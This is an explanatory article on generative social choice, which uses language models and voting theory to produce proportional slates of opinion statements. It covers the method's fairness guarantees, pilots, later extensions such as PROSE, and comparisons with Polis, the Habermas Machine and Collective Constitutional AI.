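# Generative social choice by Manuel Wüthrich and colleagues: reception, extensions and criticism

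## What did the generative social choice paper propose, and how was it received?

Generative social choice is a method for turning the free-text opinions of many people into a short list of statements that represents them in proportion to their numbers. The list, called a slate, might hold five statements for a hundred participants, in which case each statement should capture the views of about twenty of them. A large language model writes candidate statements and predicts how well each one fits each participant. A procedure from voting theory chooses which statements go on the slate. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to extend social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, to questions without a fixed list of answers.

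The paper has seven authors, listed alphabetically: Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. Wüthrich's place at the end therefore does not indicate how much he contributed. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and he and Procaccia had already worked on a related problem with Daniel Halpern, Gregory Kehne and Jamie Tucker-Foltz. Their paper, *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2023), treats the selection of representative statements as an election in which the statements are the candidates and a participant's agreement counts as a vote.

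An ordinary election needs a list of candidates, which is hard to provide for an open-ended question. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, voters could choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it. A compromise might have had far more support than either option, but it was not on the ballot. When the options are texts, there are too many to list or vote on, because a vocabulary of a million words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of fifty words. Online platforms such as Polis partly solve this by letting participants submit statements and vote on each other's, but participants still cannot vote on a compromise that none of them has written.

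Fish and colleagues argue that a language model removes both obstacles, because it can write a statement that nobody proposed and estimate from a person's own words what that person would think of it. This also makes a fair slate much harder to achieve, as Gölz pointed out at a September 2023 event (transcribed in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI*, 2023). A neglected group can now complain if any possible text would have united it, rather than only if one of a few fixed statements would have.

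### A guarantee first, then a test

Social choice theorists like to prove properties of their voting rules, but language models are, in the paper's phrase, "notoriously impervious to theoretical analysis". Fish and colleagues therefore split the work in two. They first prove that their procedure treats participants fairly if the model it relies on answers certain precisely defined questions perfectly. Then they measure how well a real model answers those questions. The proof does not depend on any particular model, so it will still hold as models improve. It does not guarantee fairness when a model answers badly, and how much fairness remains when the answers are only roughly right is a question for later work.

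The procedure needs two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* takes one participant and one statement and returns the participant's utility, a numerical rating of how well the statement captures that person's view. A *generative query* takes a group of participants and a number r and returns a new statement, ideally the one whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r equals the size of the group, the model has to maximize the lowest rating, so it will look for common ground among all members. If r is 1, only the highest rating matters, so the model can write something that suits one person perfectly and that everyone else dislikes. For values in between, the goal is the text that best unites some r members of the group, who are not chosen in advance.

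The fairness condition is *balanced justified representation*, or BJR. A slate of k statements for n participants satisfies BJR if each participant can be matched to one statement, with n/k participants per statement (rounded up or down), so that no coalition has a valid objection. A coalition has a valid objection if it has at least n/k members and there is some text and some rating level such that every member rates the text at or above that level and their own matched statement below it. With 100 participants and five statements, a coalition needs at least 20 members. Nineteen people who would all be happier with the same alternative therefore have no valid objection, and neither do 20 unhappy people if no single text would satisfy them all.

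An earlier version of *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, explains the word "balanced" in balanced justified representation (BJR) with an example in which three statements must be chosen for three participants. Two participants approve of statements A and A′, and the third approves of B and B′. A slate of A, B and B′ includes something everybody approves of, which is all that the older condition of justified representation requires, but it gives two thirds of the slate to one third of the participants. BJR rules this slate out because it matches participants evenly to statements. One of the first two participants must then be matched to B or B′, and that person can object by pointing to A.

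### The greedy process

The procedure that achieves BJR starts with all 100 participants in a pool and prompts the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who rate it highest, and removes them from the pool, since they now have a statement. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 participants until the fifth statement goes to the last 20.

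If the queries are perfect, no coalition can object. To see why, suppose 20 people could, because they would all rate some text T "excellently" or better and each of them rates their own statement lower. Consider the round in which the first of these people left the pool. All 20 were present when it began, so T was available and its 20th-highest rating would have been at least "excellently". The model returned the best text by that measure, so everyone who left in that round rates their statement at least "excellently". That includes a member of the coalition, which is a contradiction. The last 20 people in the pool may still have little in common and get a fifth statement that suits them poorly. BJR permits this as long as there was no text they would all have rated highly.

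Querying a model about only a small group of participants at a time can fail in the worst case. This mattered in 2023 because models could read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues construct populations in which a few statements are widely popular but, within any small group, some obscure statement that appeals only to that group looks just as good. The model keeps returning the obscure statements and never produces the popular ones. For 100 participants and five statements, no number of queries about 16 people at a time can guarantee BJR. Somewhat larger groups can make a guarantee possible in principle but still impractical. By the paper's formula, a process for 10,000 participants and ten statements that queries about 1,250 people at a time would need more than 10³⁵ generative queries.

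These populations are contrived, as the researchers acknowledge, because they need a separate statement for practically every subset of people. Real opinions have more structure. The standard measure of this is the *VC dimension*, which here means the size of the largest set of participants in which every subset has a statement that appeals to all its members and to nobody else in the set. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, queries about random samples of participants are enough to satisfy BJR with high probability, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the population. If people and statements are points in a three-dimensional space of opinion, and people prefer statements close to them, d is only 4.

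The result is more useful for representing a whole nation than for representing the respondents to a survey. The required sample grows in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where k is the number of statements and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With five statements, d = 4 and δ of one in a million, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. In their pilots, the researchers had only 100 people to represent and ran the basic process without random sampling.

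### The abortion pilot

The main test of the whole procedure, on the subject of abortion, took place on 8 and 9 August 2024. Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents through the online survey platform Prolific, balancing the group by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered four open questions, including what their opinions were rooted in and where they felt uncertain, and then summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements on a seven-level scale whose top two levels were "excellently" (5) and "exceptionally" (6). Responses ranged from 124 to 1,324 words, and the median participant spent 26 minutes on them.

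The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both the generative and discriminative queries. In earlier trials, a single prompt covering all participants had worked badly because the answers changed with the wording and the order of the participants, and tended to be "milquetoast" for large groups. So the researchers built the generative query out of many smaller requests. In each round they sorted the remaining participants into clusters of 20 with similar opinions, added a few tighter groups of five or ten, and had the model write a consensus statement for every group. They then used discriminative queries to predict how each remaining participant would rate each statement, and picked the statement with the best 20th-highest rating. Good statements left over from earlier rounds could be considered again.

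Three of the five statements on the resulting slate are clearly pro-choice and one is clearly pro-life. The fifth expresses discomfort with abortion, supports keeping it legal in cases of special hardship, and favours making it less common by means other than law. The researchers compare this split with a Pew Research Center poll in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

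The researchers recruited a second group of 100 people to rate the statements, to test whether the slate represented anyone besides the people it was drawn from. This group also rated a comparison slate of five statements that GPT-4o wrote directly from all the responses in one prompt. For each slate, the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Slate from the process | Slate written directly by GPT-4o |
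|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of matched statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition found | 5 | 9 |

Of the 100 participants, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, against 78 for the rival slate. The absolute numbers need some care because the matching was done after the ratings and chosen to make them as high as possible, which helps any slate with some variety. Without matching, the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. This doesn't count against the slate, since a statement that fits one camp exactly on a divisive subject should repel another. The comparison between the two slates is more informative because the same people rated both and the same matching was applied. The process's slate did better on every measure,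 by small margins.

The last line of the table bears most directly on BJR. For each slate, the researchers looked for the largest group whose members all rated a statement from the *other* slate at or above some level and rated their own statement below it. For the process's slate, the largest such group had five people, who gave the rating "exceptionally" to a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. For the rival slate, it had nine, who preferred a pro-choice statement. A violation of BJR would take a group of 20, so neither slate came close. But BJR concerns every possible text, and this search covered only five alternatives per slate. A text that nobody wrote might unite a larger group, and Fish and colleagues say they cannot settle the question.

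For high-stakes decisions, "Generative Social Choice" suggests a safeguard that does not rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the finished slate and on statements from other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation of BJR.

### Earlier versions and the chatbot pilot

The first version of the paper, from 2023, did not include the abortion study or any other new survey. It used yes-or-no approval instead of ratings, and tried GPT-4 on three existing sets of opinions: Polis discussions about the minimum wage in Seattle and about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a Reddit thread on global warming. It also aimed for a stronger condition, under which larger groups deserve several statements they approve of. In practice this led to slates full of near-identical statements, even though the prompt told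 the model to avoid repetition. Later versions replaced this condition with BJR.

Much of the project's funding came from OpenAI. In May 2023 the company announced grants for experiments in public input on how AI should behave, and it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Each team received $100,000, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The paper also acknowledges the US Office of Naval Research, and several authors had their own funding, which for Wüthrich came from the Swiss National Science Foundation. When the ten teams presented their work at an event in September 2023, Gölz credited Wüthrich and Procaccia with being among the first to connect justified representation to the choice of statements. Wüthrich then said the team was moving from approval to several levels of agreement because, with only two levels, the wording of the question determines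 how much agreement counts as approval.

The first full pilot, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, followed on 1 and 2 November 2023. The design was similar, with five statements produced from the opinions of 100 US residents and then rated by 100 new people. Of the new participants, 75 said their matched statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly", which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 93 out of 100.

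The chatbot pilot's result is easy to confuse with the 84 from the abortion pilot, but the two are not comparable. At least one later description of the method pairs the chatbot topic with GPT-4o, which was used in the abortion study. The chatbot pilot used GPT-4 and a five-level scale, and it had no rival slate for comparison. Its topic was also much less divisive than the researchers had expected. Four of the five statements call for privacy and user control over data, and the fifth calls for chatbots to be truthful. Fish and colleagues report that 72 of the 100 people who supplied opinions had raised privacy, data security or user control themselves. A slate can please nearly everyone in such a population without much balancing of competing camps, so the lower number from the abortion pilot is better evidence that the method can represent disagreement.

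*Generative Social Choice* (2024) appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in New Haven in July 2024. Its proceedings entry is a single page, which is common there for work headed to a journal. The March 2025 preprint replaces the chatbot pilot with the abortion pilot. The 52-page journal version was published in 2026 in the *Journal of the ACM*, one of the most selective journals in computer science.

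### Reception

The press wrote mostly about OpenAI's programme and hardly at all about the mathematics. When the company announced in January 2024 that a new "Collective Alignment" team would build on the grant projects, a VentureBeat writer admitted in *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* to having giggled at the idea. OpenAI's own brief, friendly summary of this project said the team had found a way to highlight a few key positions that show the range of opinion while finding some common ground.

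Among researchers, the bluntest assessment came partly from the original team. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Fish and Procaccia, writing with Niclas Boehmer, call the framework a compelling vision and the first implementation "largely a proof of concept". Others have cited the work more in passing. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025), which models groups that propose and vote on paragraphs of a shared text, describes generative social choice in one sentence as survey-based collection of preferences combined with statements from a language model. That is accurate, but it omits the proportionality guarantee, which is the purpose of the mathematics, so it would describe the GPT-4o rival slate equally well.

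By 2026, combining voting theory with language models had become a research programme in its own right. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) set out an agenda for the whole field of computational social choice, centred on using text-processing algorithms in the design and analysis of collective decisions. Its nine authors include none of the seven who wrote the generative social choice paper. It was published that September in the proceedings of the ACM AI Leadership Summit.

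Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, present the method as one answer to a problem that arises in deliberation but not in ordinary voting, where there are too many options to list and people invent and revise them along the way. Their survey discusses it alongside Polis, the similar platform Remesh, and the Habermas Machine, a system that uses language models to write statements people with different views might jointly endorse. Bailey Flanigan has written papers with both Gölz and Procaccia, so this is recognition from close colleagues.

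Flanigan and Volić end their survey by warning that it is a mistake to collect free text, ask a language model for a summary and treat the result as democratic judgment. They argue that formal guarantees keep the model's role explicit and controlled. The rival slate in the abortion pilot was produced in more or less the way they warn against, and it scored 5.15, against 5.31 for the slate with a formal guarantee. On that evidence, the simpler method can look nearly as representative, so the case for the more elaborate process rests less on the ratings than on whether its guarantee holds when the model's answers are imperfect.

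## How did later work handle length limits and imperfect model answers?

In the original process, organisers fixed the number of statements in advance but not their length, so a slate of five could run to a page. The fairness proof also held only if the model's answers were perfect. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, which Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia presented as an oral at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, addresses both problems. Its method lets organisers limit the total number of words in the slate, and its fairness guarantee weakens gradually as the model's answers get worse.

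### Sharing out a word budget

Each participant controls an equal share of the word budget. If 80 participants share 160 words, each controls two, so 20 people have enough for a 40-word statement. In general, with n participants and a budget of B words, a statement of c words needs c·n/B supporters, rounded up.

The fairness condition is *cost-balanced justified representation*, or cBJR, which adapts BJR to statements of different lengths. Each participant is matched to one statement, and each statement gets as many people as its length requires (rounded up or down). As before, a slate passes if some matching leaves no coalition with a valid objection, but a coalition now has to be large enough for the length of the statement it would prefer.

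Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the condition with ten people, nine of whom hold an opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. Suppose that a tenth of the budget is enough to express either opinion perfectly. A slate with one such statement for each side gives everybody something they fully agree with, but a reader would think the two opinions equally common. cBJR excludes this slate because each statement is long enough for only one person, which leaves eight people unmatched. The statements for the majority opinion must fill nine tenths of the budget, whether as one long statement or several short ones. (An organiser could convey the same information by printing the number of supporters beside each statement, which would take far fewer words.)

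### Lowering the required rating

The generative query now takes a group, a rating level and a word limit. Among texts within the limit, it returns the one that the most members rate at or above that level. The earlier query maximized the r-th highest rating in the group.

The process starts with everyone in the pool and the highest rating level. It gets a candidate statement for each word limit on a list and uses discriminative queries to count the candidate's supporters at the current level. If a candidate has enough supporters for its length, it goes on the slate, and the required number of people leave the pool, starting with those who rate it highest. If no word limit produces a statement with enough supporters, the process lowers the level by one step and tries again. The word budget and people's opinions determine the number of statements.

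A fast version, which makes one generative query per word limit, satisfies cBJR if all answers are perfect. Errors in the predicted ratings can make it fail. If the model writes texts that people would rate exactly at the required level, but the predictions are always slightly too low, no text appears to have supporters. The process then lowers the required level until it reaches the bottom of the scale, where it accepts statements that nobody likes. A slower version allows for such errors by trying every possible word limit and, at each level, also requesting statements aimed at all the higher levels.

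### The guarantee with imperfect answers

Four numbers describe how far the answers may be off:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating, in either direction.
- γ is the share of the achievable supporters that a generated statement is sure to have. At γ = 0.8, if some text would win 30 supporters, the model's text wins at least 24.
- δ is how far below the requested level those supporters' ratings may fall.
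- μ covers the model's handling of length. At μ = 0.9 and a limit of 100 words, its text has to compete only with texts of up to 90 words. The researchers added this number because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

The slower version satisfies (2β+δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. This means that a coalition has a valid objection only if every member falls short by more than 2β+δ rating levels and the coalition is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual required size.

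With 80 participants and 160 words, as before, a 40-word statement normally needs 20 supporters. If β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, this threshold is multiplied by 1/0.72, or about 1.39, so the guarantee only rules out coalitions of at least 28 people whose members all fall more than two levels short.

To see why it does rule those out, suppose 28 people would all rate some 40-word text at 6, the top level. When the required level has dropped to 5, the process also requests texts aimed at level 6, including one of at most 44 words. Since 90% of 44 rounds up to 40, the model's text is measured against the 40-word one. It must therefore have at least 80% as many supporters, which is 23 people, and a 44-word statement needs only 22. Those 23 people have predicted ratings of at least 5, so the process can add a statement. It can keep adding statements while all 28 people remain in the pool,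 so at least one of them must leave by the end of this step. That person's predicted rating is at least 5 and their true rating at least 4, which is at most two levels below 6.

A shortfall of two levels is large on a six-level scale, but Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee one smaller than 2β+δ with queries this inaccurate. For coalition size, there is a small gap between the process's guarantee and the proven limit. No algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1/μ)·|W|/(|W|γ+1), where |W| is the number of statements on the slate. With 14 statements and the error values above, this is about 1.28, while the process achieves 1.39. The gap shrinks as slates get longer, and a modified process nearly closes it if all statements count equally toward the length limit and γ and μ are known.

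Organisers can run the main process without knowing the size of the errors, but unless they have measured them, they cannot tell how strong the guarantee is.

Average performance should be better than the worst case, and simulations support this. The researchers created 100 artificial populations of 60 people with random positions on five issues, and added errors of known size to the queries. With no errors, both versions always satisfied exact cBJR. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, the fast version violated it in 65 populations and the slow version in 45. At the next larger setting, with β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, almost every slate violated it, though the violations were still much milder than the theorem allows.

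### PROSE

PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, is the practical implementation. It needs a word budget and some text about each person, such as a product review, whereas the original pilots used a structured survey with example ratings. GPT-4o answers both kinds of query.

For the generative query, GPT-4o had trouble finding groups of like-minded people in a long list of opinions. PROSE therefore clusters similar people first, choosing groups just large enough to be entitled to a statement of the requested length, and then prompts GPT-4o to write a statement for each group. To find the groups, it converts each person's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It makes a second set of embeddings from GPT-4o's predictions of how much each person would agree with 50 short statements. At every step, PROSE generates several candidate statements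 this way and chooses the one with the most predicted supporters from the new and earlier candidates.

PROSE also adjusts the discriminative query. GPT-4o gave short, generic statements high ratings, so PROSE subtracts up to one point from the predicted agreement when a statement leaves out the details of a person's opinion.

The theorem does not strictly cover PROSE as the researchers ran it, because it requires trying every possible word limit. To save money, they tried only 17 limits for the drug reviews and 12 for the city data. They also did not estimate β, γ, δ or μ for GPT-4o, so the numerical value of the guarantee for these slates is unknown.

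Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Three were sets of 80 drug reviews, each with a budget of 160 words. Two of these sets covered the same birth control pill, one with all ratings from 1 to 10 equally common and one with mostly extreme ratings, and the third covered a weight-loss drug. The fourth dataset came from the Polis discussion in Bowling Green, with 41 hand-picked participants and a budget of 164 words. None of these people saw the slates. A separate GPT-4o prompt estimated their utilities on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 means that a statement captures most of a person's opinion with some omissions or contradictions.

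The first of four baselines was PROSE with five statements of unlimited length, as a stand-in for the original method. The second clustered the participants once and wrote a statement for each cluster. The other two each asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate in a single prompt, one with everybody's opinions and one with only the topic. The table gives the mean utility and, in brackets, the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that gave some coalition a valid objection under cBJR.

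| | Birth control (even ratings) | Birth control (mostly extreme) | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20* (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt, all opinions | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
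| One prompt, topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15* (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

*Difference in mean utility from PROSE not significant at the 5% level.

PROSE had the highest mean and the fewest violations on every dataset. The paper slightly overstates PROSE's gains in utility, describing them as statistically significant and between 10% and 40%. Two of the 16 comparisons, both on the weight-loss reviews, are not significant (p = 0.224 and p = 0.053), and the smallest gain is 6%. Ten would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

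One of those two exceptions is awkward for the method because GPT-4o did better without reading the weight-loss reviews. The slate it wrote from the topic alone scored 3.15, while the slate it wrote after reading all the reviews scored 2.75. GPT-4o could apparently already predict what people say about this drug. Public reviews of a well-known medicine are therefore a weak test of whether a method uses what its participants say. The Bowling Green data, where the topic-only slate came last, are a better test.

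The comparison of means was somewhat unfair to PROSE. The researchers matched people to the single-prompt slates to maximize the final scores, but kept PROSE's original matching for its slates. Rematching would typically have raised PROSE's mean by about 15%. The violation rates, however, favor PROSE, because all the sampled alternatives were statements that PROSE had generated and could have put on its slate. A single violation is enough to break exact cBJR, so by these estimated utilities none of the four PROSE slates satisfies it.

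The slates are repetitive. The one for the evenly rated birth control reviews has 14 statements, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and the same sentence with "subside" in place of "settle down". Another statement is just the word "Disappointing." Six of the 19 statements for Bowling Green are about traffic. Boehmer and colleagues trace this repetition to the falling rating level. A long statement that would unite a large group often just misses the highest level, while a short one for a few of the group's members reaches it. Once those members leave the pool, the long statement has too few supporters, even at a lower level. cBJR does not discourage such near-duplicates.

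Each run took 31 to 65 minutes and used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens (words or pieces of words), but fewer than 100,000 output tokens. The version with five statements needed about a fifth as many tokens. Its slates scored lower than the others, even though they were two to three times longer than the others' length budget allowed.

### Better clusters

Boehmer and colleagues say the generative query is the part that most needs improvement, since it performs worse when the group is large and diverse. Its first step may contribute to this, because ordinary embeddings place texts close together when they discuss the same topic in similar words, even if the people who wrote them disagree completely.

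*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example from the abortion pilot. One participant wrote that abortion should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The researchers had GPT-4o write one version with the opposite opinion in almost the same words, and another with the same opinion in different words. With a standard embedding model, the opposing version had a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than the agreeing version did (0.82).

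They then tested embeddings on 1.46 million comparisons from 11 sets of real opinions and votes. A comparison counted as correct if the embedding of a participant's own text was closer to a statement the person preferred than to one they liked less, so guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which PROSE uses, averaged 62.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.6% for the people who had written at length in the abortion pilot, but only 57.7% for Bowling Green.

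The difference in similarity between two statements can be written as Δ_S + Δ_T, where Δ_S comes from opinions and values and Δ_T from wording and style. Standard similarity gives both terms equal weight. Blair and colleagues trained a model on artificial examples in which the two terms have opposite signs, and proved that giving Δ_T less weight reduces the prediction error on such examples. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6% on the real data, and from 57.6% to 65.1% on Bowling Green. Where votes on the topic itself were available, a simple adjustment learned from them reached 77.6% accuracy.

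The gain for clustering was smaller. Participants on the discussion platform Remesh agreed more often with comments from their own cluster than with comments from other clusters, by 5.6 percentage points with the standard model and 6.7 with the trained one. Nobody has yet tried the new embeddings inside PROSE, and they may not help much there, because PROSE already has its second set of embeddings, based on predicted agreement, and checks every statement with discriminative queries before accepting it. Bad clusters would mostly make it miss good statements, which corresponds to a lower γ. Short comments also limit what any embedding can do. GPT-4o classified a sample of the trained model's errors and attributed 73% of those on Bowling Green to participants writing too little to reveal their preferences.

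### Fairness in each word

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object to the second step, prompting a model to write for the whole group, because nobody can see how the model trades off one person's view against another's. They instead build the statement one token at a time. A language model prompted with one participant's opinion represents that person, and the probability it gives to a possible next token counts as the person's support for that token. The person's utility for a whole statement is the product of these probabilities.

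Blair and Larson can prove fairness without assuming that a model obeys its instructions, because all possible statements now form a tree with known utilities. They compute a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities. This lottery is in the *ex-ante core*. For example, a group that makes up 30% of the participants cannot use 30% of the probability to build its own lottery that is better for some of its members and worse for none. This guarantee applies only to the lottery, so the one statement drawn from it may still suit only some people. The tree also grows exponentially with the length of the text. Blair and Larson confirmed the result on a tree of four-token statements, and showed that choosing several tokens at once, a common shortcut, can make the outcome arbitrarily worse.

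To produce a single statement, they search the tree for the text that is best for the least satisfied person. In the main experiment, this search clearly beat the alternatives, scoring 2.87 against 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples (lower is better). However, the search optimizes this same score. In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each participant, and the best of 50 ordinary samples did better than the search.

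The score can be misleading. On the Bowling Green data, the search scored 3.29, against 6.17 for the best of four samples, but its statement omits internet access, the subject of three statements on PROSE's slate. The utilities are also a weak point. Blair and Larson compared them with ratings on abortion from 42 participants and found the correlation "still somewhat low", though it improved when the model was given more of each person's opinion.

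### Choosing people instead of writing statements

PROSE would be far too slow for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed *simulation-augmented generation* in 2026, in which a chatbot that receives a contentious question first collects answers from simulations of individual people and then combines them into a reply. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out which few people to simulate. The candidates are the answers of individuals, so no model has to write a statement that unites a group.

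The selection resembles the way PROSE lowers its rating level. The answers are points in an embedding space, and every person starts with one unit of money. A circle grows around each answer until the people inside one circle together have n/k units, where n is the number of people and k the number of answers wanted. The process selects that circle's answer, takes n/k units from the people inside and continues. A group with a share ℓ/k of the people is guaranteed at least ℓ selected answers, each at least as close to some member as any unselected answer is to the member farthest from it. A small model predicts where each person's answer would lie, so the system needs to simulate only the k people selected.

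The researchers also prove that a random sample can stand in for a large population. They say a sample of about 9,000 is enough for eight billion people and ten answers, with a margin of three percentage points on group size. Their formula gives about 16,000 for that margin, and 9,000 for a margin of four points. The guarantee is also loose. If all members of a group lie within some angle of a shared answer, the group is guaranteed answers within four times that angle, which rules out no answers once the angle reaches 45 degrees.

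Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on simulations of 310 Remesh participants discussing campus protests and of Reddit users judging personal disputes. The method met the condition more often than random selection or standard clustering for every k from three to ten, though less often as k grew. They measured how well the selected answers represented the other simulations, but did not check them against the opinions of the people being simulated. The distances came from the embedding model of Blair and colleagues, so neither the selection nor the test could detect disagreement that this model misses.

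## How does it differ from Polis, the Habermas Machine and Collective Constitutional AI?

Generative social choice shows disagreement by giving any sufficiently large minority its own statement. The other three systems are designed to find agreement. Polis identifies statements that every camp accepts, the Habermas Machine writes one text for the whole group, and Collective Constitutional AI trains a language model on principles with broad support.

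### Polis

On Polis, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The software uses the votes to place people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. To find common ground, Polis can rank statements by *group-aware consensus*. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees, and it multiplies these probabilities. With two groups, a statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19, even if the first group is ten times larger and 88% of all participants agree. This keeps large groups from outvoting small ones, but the ranking doesn't reflect how common each view is.

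According to the online catalogue Participedia, the creators of Polis were responding to the communication problems of Iran's Green Revolution and Occupy Wall Street. They made the software open source in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report that local and national decision-making bodies have used the software, with direct effects on legislation. Most of these authors worked for the company behind Polis, but there is still more evidence of practical use for Polis than for the other three systems, whose published tests were research exercises.

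In 2023 Christopher Small and others considered how language models might help Polis with tasks such as moderating, summarising and predicting votes. They proposed no specific algorithm for the summaries, and Fish and colleagues suggest that generative social choice could provide one. Polis and generative social choice are therefore compatible, and PROSE has produced a slate from a Polis discussion.

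### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. David Parkes co-wrote both *Generative Social Choice* and the paper that introduced the machine, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The two systems have similar parts, but in the Habermas Machine the participants also vote on the statements.

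A typical group has five members, who never talk to each other directly. For each question, they go through these steps:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model trained for this task writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner.
3. The system repeats the second step to get four finalists, which the members rank themselves. The Schulze rule picks the winner again.
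4. The members write critiques of the winning statement. The system uses them to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.
5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze rule compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. If the results form a cycle instead, the rule resolves it by the strength of the victories. DeepMind chose the rule partly so that near-identical statements would not split the vote.

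To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because the experiment had no critique round. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. According to the paper's summary, outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

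In three experiments, participants preferred the statements revised in response to critiques 64% to 68% of the time. Deliberation also brought groups closer to agreement, widening the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question by about eight percentage points. Only reading and rating each other's opinions did not have this effect. Groups also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, gave similar results.

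So far the researchers have tested only small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that maximizing endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further rounds. Participants could check the statements at every stage, but the researchers have not yet shown that the procedure works.

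Other scholars question whether deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want it to. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in 2024, when they wrote that people may endorse a group statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement, even if it doesn't match their own view.

### Collective Constitutional AI

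Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, leaving 275 statements.

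The votes divided participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

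*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule, but the selection was stricter. The lowest score on the list was 0.723. Since the score is the product of each group's probability of agreeing, at least 72.3% of *each* group had to agree with a statement. The smaller group could therefore block a principle but not add one that the larger group rejected. People who disagreed with most of their own group had no such protection.

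The researchers measured the effect by training one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and race. The two models performed about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

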